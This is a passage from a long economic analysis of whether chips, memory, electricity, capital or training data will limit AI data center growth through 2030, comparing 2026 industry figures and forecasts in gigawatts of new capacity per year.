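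Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for measuring a chip shortage. AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimeter of silicon. Patel suggests that designers could double this with better cooling and might get 20% more computation from each chip. The same wafers would then draw twice as much power but do only 20% more computation. When chips rather than power are scarce, computation per wafer is a better measure than computation per watt.

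### Signs of a chip shortage in 2026

TSMC's 3 nm process became crowded because most of the industry moved to it at about the same time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU from its seventh version, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X, along with the new processors and networking chips that go into the same servers. In March, Patel said that TSMC was not raising its prices, but by June TechNode reported that 3 nm prices were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year. C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC, told reporters that month, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that TSMC was still short of capacity for its two most advanced processes and for packaging.

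Memory prices had risen further. In March, Patel said that ordinary DRAM had risen from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, and he expected the price to double again. He also estimated that memory would account for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capex in 2026, including Nvidia's markup on the memory in its chips.

SK Hynix has pushed back its estimate of when the memory shortage will end. In October 2025 it expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix*. A year later it expected demand for memory in general to exceed supply through 2030, and blamed how difficult the newest processes are and how long fabs take to build. The company has an obvious reason to say this, since memory makers need to talk up their future profits, as TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* points out. Ganglani (2026), in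 *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, noted that SK Hynix had just reported record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion.

SK Hynix's contracts are better evidence of a shortage than its forecast. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Buyers would have little reason to commit so early if they expected plenty of memory at lower prices. ASML's customers have also begun ordering machines for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware, which reports that ASML now doubts its planned output will meet demand in either 2027 or 2028.

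These signs strongly suggest that chips were not plentiful in 2026, but they don't show that chips were the only shortage. TSMC seems unsure too. It reported in the autumn that AI demand still exceeded supply, but it was also sending staff to the United States to check whether data centers were on schedule and would have electricity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*. TSMC considers the risk of power shortages when it decides how many fabs to build. If it underestimates how much power will be available and builds cautiously, chips could run short later.

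### Why China is short of chips and not power

China has the opposite mix of resources from the United States, so chips are the binding constraint for Chinese AI companies. China's electricity supply is growing fast enough that Musk left the country out of his forecast, but export restrictions bar its chipmakers from buying EUV machines or the most advanced of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They make 7 nm chips by exposing the finest layers several times on DUV machines. Huawei partly compensates by putting two processors in one package.

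Patel thinks this will last through 2030. He expects China to make its own DUV machines by then, perhaps 100 a year, though he says that number is a guess. He also expects it to have only a few working EUV machines, because ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 10 GW by the end of 2027, and he sees no Chinese AI company growing nearly as fast.

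The comparison shows that abundant electricity isn't enough to scale AI. But we can't infer from it which input will run short in the United States, because China's chip shortage is largely the result of policy restrictions, which would hold Chinese companies back even if the world's fabs had spare capacity. American companies can bid for nearly everything those fabs produce, and Patel says that over 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, where new power takes much longer to add. The restrictions may make an American power shortage more likely, since they remove a large group of rival buyers and leave more chips for American companies to power.

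### Older fabs, better designs and faster expansion

When the power grid was too slow to supply them, data center builders found other sources of electricity. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chipmakers could similarly add supply by returning to their 7 nm fabs. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the much newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could also apply to chips made on the older process. Patel suggested that 7 nm fabs might add enough chips to use another 50 or 100 GW.

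Dylan Patel answered that counting operations understates the difference between newer and older chips. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at least ten times faster inside a chip than between chips. A newer manufacturing process fits more of the work into each chip, so the system spends less time waiting. As evidence, he said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run two leading Chinese models about 20 times faster than its older Hopper chips when each user receives 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, although Blackwell is only two or three times faster at raw arithmetic.

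This example doesn't support his point very well. By his own account, Nvidia makes Hopper and Blackwell on the same process generation, so the 20-fold gain must have come from design and networking, and he agrees that Nvidia could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips. His more convincing point is that 7 nm chips would use more electricity for the same work. They would help a company with spare power and no chips, but could make matters worse for one short of both.

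Chipmakers could also ease the memory shortage by using ordinary DRAM in place of HBM, which would yield three or four times as much memory from each wafer. Processors would then spend much of their time waiting for data, so models would run more slowly. That might be acceptable for AI agents that work on their own for hours, but Patel doubts that customers want slower models. He estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed, but it has chosen not to.

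3D DRAM, which stacks the memory cells themselves, is more promising. It would store far more data per EUV exposure, so memory supply would depend less on ASML's output. Patel thinks it is very likely to succeed, but only around the end of the decade, and fabs would need extensive new equipment to make it. In November 2026, *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти для искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported that TSMC had begun work on 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request and might build or buy fabs for it. A new manufacturer could eventually add a lot of supply, but it is unlikely to add much before 2029.

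The supply chain may also expand faster than Patel expects, as ASML's new plans suggest. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, which adds capacity without a new fab. Musk has proposed building a fab that would make a million wafers a month. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but doubts he could quickly learn to make advanced chips, because TSMC's methods depend on long experience that even Intel and Samsung have struggled to match.

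How fast manufacturers expand will depend partly on whether they trust demand to last. Memory makers have often built too much in good years, after which prices collapsed. 聯合新聞網 reports that SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, argues this is less likely now because the company designs more of its memory for particular customers and can foresee what they will need. But those customers can pay for the new capacity only if AI earns enough, or if investors still believe it will.

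## The case that money or data runs short first

Chipmakers and power companies expand only if someone will pay for what they build. AI companies commit to computing capacity years before their customers pay for it, so they rely on lenders and shareholders who expect AI revenue to repay them. People who expect capital to run short before chips or power point out that investors can change their minds in weeks, while a fab or a gas turbine takes years to add. If investors stopped funding AI companies, building would stop while chips and power were still available.

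If developers ran out of useful training data, such as text, extra computing would improve their models less. Companies could still buy more chips and power, but they would have less reason to.

### Capex, cash flow and debt

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 capex plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 to $740 billion. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and Fitzgerald's figures imply that these four spent about $250 billion in 2024.

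Their operations still bring in a great deal of cash, but for three of the four it no longer covers capex. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about −$45 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times. The table uses Finance.ua's figures, except for Alphabet's capex, which comes from 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

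| Third quarter of 2026 | Capex | Free cash flow | Operating cash flow (sum of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $42 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $42 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $33 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | about $60 billion |

The last column is approximate, particularly for Microsoft, whose capex figure includes leased equipment.

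Borrowing covers much of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Companies are also issuing stock, and Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Finance.ua reports that the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing that sale, so some of the money Meta spends on chips may come from the companies that sell them.

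The plans for 2027 are larger still. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend as much as $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, LaC News24 reports. Colette Kress of Nvidia forecast that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), though Nvidia benefits when investors believe such numbers. Alphabet's finance chief has promised only a large increase. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and then fall, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

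Bank of America's figures weaken the capital argument. They imply that hyperscalers' operations would bring in about $1 trillion in 2027, enough to pay for 86% of the spending. If the bank counts roughly the same companies as Fitzgerald, the hyperscalers could stop borrowing and still spend more in 2027 than in 2026, so a retreat by lenders would slow the growth in their spending without ending it. Contracts would also delay any stop, since Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September.

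Shareholders may be harder to satisfy than lenders. Alphabet lost 13% of its market value after it reported its third-quarter results. Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capex into short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. These assets bring in revenue sooner, but they also have to earn back their cost within a few years, or even sooner if critics are right that AI chips have a useful life of three years or less.

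### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and have promised

The return on this spending depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which Patel describes as the biggest customers of the companies building the data centers.

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). In February 2026 it told investors that its future computing would cost around $600 billion. By July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). It has signed about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Spread evenly over five years, that would be $150 billion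 a year, well above the $105 billion of revenue it reportedly expects in 2027.

Investors have to cover the difference, which companies call cash burn. OpenAI has forecast that it will burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. More recent figures, from unnamed sources, are $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If the five-year total still holds, OpenAI will burn about $193 billion of it between 2028 and 2030.

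OpenAI's recent sales are a worrying sign for those investors. Its annualized revenue, which projects a full year from current subscriptions and recent usage, was $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify the report, but one of its own sources had put September's figure at $50 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had told investors it expected to reach $70 billion by year-end, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

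Anthropic's figures are firmer because it published them in the filing for its initial public offering (IPO). Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Subtracting first-half revenue leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, 46% more than in the second. Second-quarter revenue was two and a half times first-quarter revenue, so growth has slowed but remains very fast.

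Anthropic's computing costs have grown more slowly than its revenue. They fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year came from an accounting rule. The notes that its investors can exchange for shares rose in value along with the company, and Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss.

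| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13 billion (press report) | $4.6 billion (filing) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (press report) | $16.9 billion (filing) |
| Cash flow in 2026 | −$45 billion, full year (unnamed sources) | +$3.9 billion, first half (filing) |
| Computing commitments | about $750 billion by 2030 (press report) | up to $807 billion over ten years, partly conditional (newspaper tally) |
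| Cash at the end of September | over $130 billion (company statement) | about $131 billion, before the IPO (filing) |

The two cash figures for Anthropic are from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The best reply to the capital argument is that these revenues are growing quickly. In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI considered what would justify a training cluster costing about $200 billion in 2030. It argued that AI developers' revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before then if it kept tripling each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $17.6 billion in 2025. OpenAI expects $35 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), and Anthropic will earn about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. Their combined revenue would then be about $85 billion, nearly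 five times the 2025 total.

It is still only about 12% of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. They also use the computing for advertising, search and other cloud customers, so AI developers don't have to repay all of that spending. But the gap is wide enough that investors are betting on several more years of rapid growth.

### Two losses of confidence

Patel says that in the second half of 2025, investors began to doubt that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, two of its suppliers, fell sharply. CoreWeave had sold nearly all its capacity on contracts of more than three years, but such contracts protect a supplier only if the customer can pay. For about four months, Patel says, suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money.

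OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it had raised $110 billion, which made suppliers willing to sign with it again. If Patel is right, money was OpenAI's binding constraint while suppliers were refusing to sign. But he doesn't name those suppliers, and his account doesn't show that the industry as a whole built less.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had limited spending on computing because the company could go bankrupt if revenue arrived later than expected. Dwarkesh Patel thought this inconsistent with Amodei's forecast that AI would match a "data center of geniuses" within a few years, which should earn trillions of dollars. But a company can be right about what AI will eventually earn and still fail if the revenue comes a year after the bills. Such caution can hold back spending even when investors are willing to provide more.

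Investors lost confidence a second time in November 2026, after the Democratic Party's victory in the US midterm elections raised fears of limits on data center construction. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on November 5, a loss of $2.5 trillion, according to Lee's *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears*. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller cloud companies to raise money.

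In this case, fear of a permit shortage made money scarcer. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. A lender who expects a data center to open late will charge more or refuse the loan, so a political limit that wouldn't take effect until 2028 can stop a project in 2026.

Even so, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion two weeks later, the most ever raised in an IPO. It sold the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. But prospective investors, who had valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after the sell-off, The Paypers reports. OpenAI had more trouble. It cut a planned funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion of that, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The leading companies could still raise money,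 though it had become more expensive and investors more selective.

### Warnings of overbuilding

Some critics doubt that the demand will arrive. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst, warned in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that the United States could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and power plants. As a precedent, he cites the US coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Developers built hundreds of unneeded power plants, and investors lost money.

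Lovins reasons that AI's electricity use equals the demand for AI services multiplied by the electricity used per unit of service. Nobody can predict either number well. He says efficiency roughly quadruples each year, so demand would have to quadruple each year just to keep electricity use level. He also notes that data centers accounted for only about 5% of the growth in world electricity use in 2024.

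Lovins cites an estimate that AI would use 11% of the power going to data centers worldwide in 2025, which now looks too low. By Epoch AI's count, AI had a little over a quarter of data center capacity at the end of that year. Capacity is only a rough guide to use, but the gap is large. AI's power needs also nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026, so demand has so far grown faster than efficiency.

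The coal precedent supports the capital argument less than it first seems to. People used vastly more computing after 1999, and the electricity forecast failed largely because computers became more efficient. If AI repeats that history, power companies may lose money while AI companies keep growing.

Lovins's warning matters more for how utilities behave. A power plant lasts for decades, so a utility that builds one for a data center may have to charge its other customers for it if the data center fails. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance. That would protect households, but a developer with weak credit might then be unable to get electricity at any price. Utilities that share his doubts may also build too little, in which case fear of an AI bust would help cause the power shortage that Musk predicts.

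### The supply of training data

Developers train language models largely on text that people have written and put online. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They left out text too poor to use, then raised the total because a model can learn from the same text several times. They expected developers to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032. In the paper's first version, from 2022, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

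These dates depend on how fast training datasets grow, and Epoch AI puts recent growth at 2.7 times a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would reach about 300 trillion in three years. The dates apply only to public text written by people, and developers now have other sources of data.

Developers can supplement human-written text with synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful methods more likely. The model's own attempts become the training material, so developers can use computing power to make data. Epoch AI concludes that human text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole will not, and adds that images, video and other material can also supplement text.

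This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. No program can check whether a business strategy is good, so developers may have to pay specialists for examples instead. Sales figures fit this pattern, since much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software, where automatic checking is easiest. That suggests more training is still worthwhile in such fields, but it provides little evidence about fields where checking is hard.

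A data limit would be hard to recognize from outside because it would look like a shortage of money. Each additional chip would improve the next model less, so companies would offer less for chips and electricity. A power shortage, by contrast, makes each chip that a company can switch on more valuable. Scarce data would affect inference less than training, since a finished model can serve more customers without more training data.

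OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 could be an early sign. The Journal's sources blamed it largely on GPT-6.2's disappointing debut, and a shortage of useful data is one possible reason a new model might disappoint. But sales had surged after GPT-6's release only weeks before, and competition from Anthropic could explain the slowdown just as well.

### Signs that money had become the limit

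If money became the binding constraint for the whole industry, suppliers would have chips and powered buildings that they could not sell at current prices. Falling chip rents would be the clearest sign. In early 2026, AI companies were still renting H100s for well above what the chips cost to deploy. If rents fell towards that cost and buyers stopped paying in advance for memory and turbines, the likely reason would be weak demand or a lack of finance.

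Data center rents are better than share prices for telling a money shortage from a construction ban, because share prices could fall in either case. A ban would limit the supply of computing, so existing data centers could charge more. If AI companies ran out of money, those data centers would have to charge less.

Most of the evidence from late 2026 still suggests that money is not running short. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centers in its third quarter and forecast further growth. Microsoft did cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion, but it blamed outside providers for delivering capacity late. Its finance chief said these were companies that rent out AI chips, the kind that depend most on borrowed money. Neither she nor the companies said that lenders had caused the delays. If lenders did cause them, a shortage of money led to Microsoft's late deliveries and could easily be mistaken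 for a shortage of chips or power.

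## The limits compared in gigawatts per year

Another way to find the scarcest input is to estimate how much AI the supply of each input could support and see which supports the least. Epoch AI published the first systematic comparison of this kind, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in August 2024, estimating the largest training run that each input would allow. Measuring gigawatts of new capacity per year instead covers inference as well as training, and makes it easier to include capital.

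### Epoch AI's study of 2024

In 2024, the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2e29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros.) Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible. It estimated a range for each limit, assuming training would last two to nine months.

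| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power over many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | not a supply | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

To estimate how much power a run of 2e29 FLOP would need, the researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts (MW) in all. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient, a less precise number format to halve the energy per operation, and training to last three times as long. Together these divide the power by 24:

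27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

They rounded this to 6 GW. On the supply side, they expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of the 90 going to AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for one training run. That gives about 8 GW spread over many sites, enough for 2e29 FLOP.

Latency is the minimum time that sequential steps take. Developers train a model on batches of data, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in sequence, forwards and then backwards, before they can update the model. On a very large cluster, each layer takes at least 290 to 440 microseconds per batch, and adding chips doesn't shorten this. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but past a certain size they bring little benefit. A run that must finish within nine months therefore has a maximum size, though that maximum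 is well above what power would allow.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. In its median forecast, one company could gather enough chips for a training run of 9e29 FLOP. At 6 GW for every 2e29 FLOP, that run would draw about 27 GW, more than three times the 8 GW available. However, the ranges overlap heavily, and Epoch cautiously assumed that power would grow only as fast as utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. It also thought that, with three to five years of planning, power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has expanded on a similar scale before. Patel makes a similar argument but expects chips to run short before power.

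The forecast of 30 GW for AI in the United States by 2030 now looks much too low. By Epoch AI's count, the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW. If half to three-quarters of those chips are in the United States, and the total power that AI chips need keeps growing about 1.9-fold a year, the country will pass 30 GW in 2026 or early 2027.

Another of the study's assumptions erred in the opposite direction. It allowed a single run to use 26% of US AI capacity, but Epoch AI estimated in *AI in 2030* that individual frontier runs were using only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing. Even if only half of that installed computing was in the United States, a run would use about 5% of US capacity. The two errors partly cancel out, so 2e29 FLOP could still be about right.

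### Forecasts from 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning large groups of AI chips on one campus. Each year, the number of chips in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6, their hardware cost by 1.9 and their power needs by 2. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 MW. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

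Pilz and colleagues thought companies could get the chips and the money. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production by then, and Amazon was already planning to spend more than $100 billion in 2025 alone. But no industrial site had used close to 9 GW, so they expected power to be the main constraint and thought companies would respond by spreading training over several sites. This conclusion is about the largest single system and doesn't imply that the industry as a whole would run out of power.

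So far, single sites have grown faster than the forecast of 600 MW for June 2026 and 1 GW for June 2027. By November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling would add about 20% to that. These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

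The record for power at one site may grow more slowly over the next few years. Epoch AI found that it had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would reach about 3.6 GW by mid-2028. But the largest project on the November list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is due to reach only 2.26 GW by then, close to the 2 GW that Pilz and colleagues projected. The list leaves out sites where construction hasn't started, so a larger one could still open by then. The 2024 study projected 1 to 5 GW at one site by 2030. Companies have already reached the low end of that range, but no project on the list comes near 5 GW.

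The cost forecast has held up less well. Pilz and colleagues estimated about $22 billion per gigawatt for the hardware and another $10 billion for the building, so a 9 GW system would cost $290 billion. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $450 billion, or about $360 billion if the 9 GW includes cooling and losses. Even the richest companies would find it harder to pay for such a system in 2030 than the 2025 figures suggested.

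*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, forecast the power needs of training runs rather than whole sites. It divided the growth in training computation, about 4.2-fold a year, by the expected yearly gains in hardware efficiency (33 to 52%) and in the length of training runs (10 to 20%). It concluded that power needs would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from around 100 MW in early 2025 to 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

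The forecast growth is faster than the historical trend because EPRI expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. A company that trains for more than about 15 months will lose to a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods. If runs can't get longer, developers need more chips running at once, and therefore more power, to do the same computation. They might instead accept slower growth in computation, in which case the forecast is too high.

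The forecast describes what developers would want, since the researchers didn't model whether anyone could supply it. Epoch AI warned in its summary of the report that growth at the upper end might not be feasible.

EPRI also expected total AI capacity to grow from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 to more than 100 GW in 2030, about half of it in the United States. That forecast now looks too cautious, because capacity starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and growing at the report's rate of 60 to 70% a year would pass 100 GW during 2028. Part of the difference arises because the newer estimate of 30 GW allows more power for cooling, networking and other equipment.

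### One year's growth in gigawatts

A gigawatt of critical IT power costs $50 billion, so we can convert spending into gigawatts to compare it with chips and power. The four largest hyperscalers planned roughly $725 billion of capex for 2026, enough for 14.5 GW. This is only a rough guide to the capacity added that year, because some of the money pays for later years and some has nothing to do with AI. It also leaves out what the four companies spent in 2025 on 2026 capacity, and what other companies are building. Patel puts spending across the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion, which would buy 20 GW.

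Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW and growth of 1.9-fold a year imply that manufacturers will sell another 27 GW of chips during 2026. That total includes cooling and losses, and the critical IT power alone is between 21 and 23 GW.

Estimates for power and buildings vary more. Patel expected about 20 GW of new critical IT power in the United States alone in 2026, while Quartz (2026) reported that planned projects could add more than 20 GW worldwide. Sightline Climate counted only about 5 GW under construction, but if no more than that had opened, most of the chips sold in 2026 would be in storage, and there is little sign of that. A worldwide total of around 20 GW seems more likely, which would make Patel's US figure too high unless it includes data centers that don't run AI.

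Gartner's forecasts give an indirect estimate of power for 2027. Gartner expected AI servers to use about 175 TWh in 2026, or 31% of data center electricity, and Tom's Hardware reports a Gartner forecast of 258 TWh for 2027. The increase of 83 TWh equals an average draw of 9.5 GW. If AI data centers use about half of their capacity, as data centers generally do in Gartner's figures, this increase would require about 19 GW of new capacity.

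| New capacity per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, at $50 billion per GW | 14.5–20 GW | 23–26 GW | 50–95 GW if capex grows 30–60% a year |
| Chips | 21–23 GW | 35–38 GW if TSMC's 3 nm lines made only AI chips | 100–200 GW if EUV machines are the only limit |
| Power and buildings | about 20 GW | about 19 GW | 30–40 GW in published forecasts |

The money figures for 2027 come from the capex forecasts of Bank of America and Nvidia. The lower figure for power in 2030 is the average yearly increase in capacity if the world's data centers double from 120 GW in four years, as the IEA projects. The higher figure is the growth in AI capacity that EPRI's forecast implies for its final year.

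Many of the table's figures aren't limits, so the table doesn't prove that power runs short first. A company that can't get enough chips will order less power and plan less capex, so the three figures for any one year tend to converge whichever input is scarce. That is probably why the 2026 estimates are so close together. EPRI's figure is a forecast of demand, so it doesn't measure how much power the world could build.

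### How the order changes with the year

On these figures, capital would limit growth in 2030 well before the EUV ceiling of 200 GW a year. Building that much would cost about $10 trillion, a sixth of the roughly $60 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the world's workers are paid each year. Hyperscaler capex would have to double every year after 2027 to reach $10 trillion in 2030. Even if it grew 60% a year, roughly the rate expected between 2026 and 2027, it would pay for only about 95 GW.

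That is close to the 100 GW that EUV machines would support if half their time went to AI chips. Chips and money could therefore limit AI at about the same point if investors stay very optimistic. If capex grew 30% a year instead, it would buy about 50 GW, and money would be the tighter limit.

Adding enough power for 200 GW of computing a year would also be difficult. At the reserve margins that grid operators use, it would take between 280 and 340 GW of new generating capacity each year, about a quarter of current US capacity. According to Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the three main turbine makers could produce 60 GW a year. If all those turbines went to on-site plants for AI, they would support between 27 and 38 GW of computing. Dylan Patel expects engines, fuel cells and other sources to bring the total to hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade, but that total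 covers several years. It might support 50 GW of computing a year, but would fall far short of 200.

Whether capital or electricity is the tighter limit in 2030 therefore depends on how many of these other generators developers can get and how fast capex grows. Chips could still be the tightest of the three limits in 2027 and 2028, because new memory fabs will only just be opening.

### Differences between countries

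Most of the power has to come from the United States. If it hosts 70% of AI data centers, the chips sold in 2026 would need about 15 GW there. That is about four times the increase that S&P Global forecast for Texas, one of the fastest-growing markets. A power shortage in a few states could slow much of the world's AI data center construction, at least until companies move elsewhere.

In China, chips remain the tighter limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the country had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. A comparison in gigawatts would overstate China's computing capacity, since its less efficient chips use more power for the same work.

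### What a gigawatt costs

Whether money or power runs out first in 2026 depends on the cost of a gigawatt. If data centers can add 20 GW, $725 billion is enough to fill them as long as a gigawatt costs no more than about $36 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the money runs out first. The system that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would cost about $40 billion per gigawatt of critical IT power, including the building, so $725 billion would buy about 18 GW. The uncertainty in the power estimates matters more than the difference between 18 and 20 GW.

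In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the cost of chips per gigawatt would halve by 2030, from about $17 billion for H100s, because it expected the price of computation to fall faster than its power use. Patel's figure suggests the cost has risen instead, but it also covers servers, networking and buildings, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Chip prices could still fall if supply catches up with demand or competition forces Nvidia to accept lower margins. The same capex would then buy more chips, which would need more electricity. An end to the chip shortage could therefore cause the power shortage Musk predicted, even without more money from investors.

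## What new and old chips are worth when power is short

When power is short, the value of a chip depends on how much computation it gets from each watt. At a site with a fixed power supply,

computation per second = power × performance per watt

so a chip that does twice as much work per watt doubles what the site can produce. This makes an efficient chip worth more than its price per operation suggests. Suppose two chips each cost $6 a year per unit of computation, and each unit earns $10. One chip does one unit per watt and the other does two. Before electricity and other running costs, the first earns $4 a year for every watt and the second earns $8. The owner could pay up to $8 a unit for the second chip, a third more than for the first, and be no worse off. An owner with power to spare would pay a premium only for the saving on electricity, which is a small part of the total cost.

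### When to replace old chips

At a site that already uses all its power, each new chip has to take the place of old ones. The owner gains the difference in output and pays for the new chips. What the old chips originally cost doesn't matter, because the owner cannot get that money back. Replacement pays when

value of computation × (new performance per watt − old performance per watt) > yearly cost of the new chips per watt

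Electricity drops out of the comparison because the site uses the same amount either way. If the owner can sell the old chips, the proceeds reduce the cost on the right-hand side.

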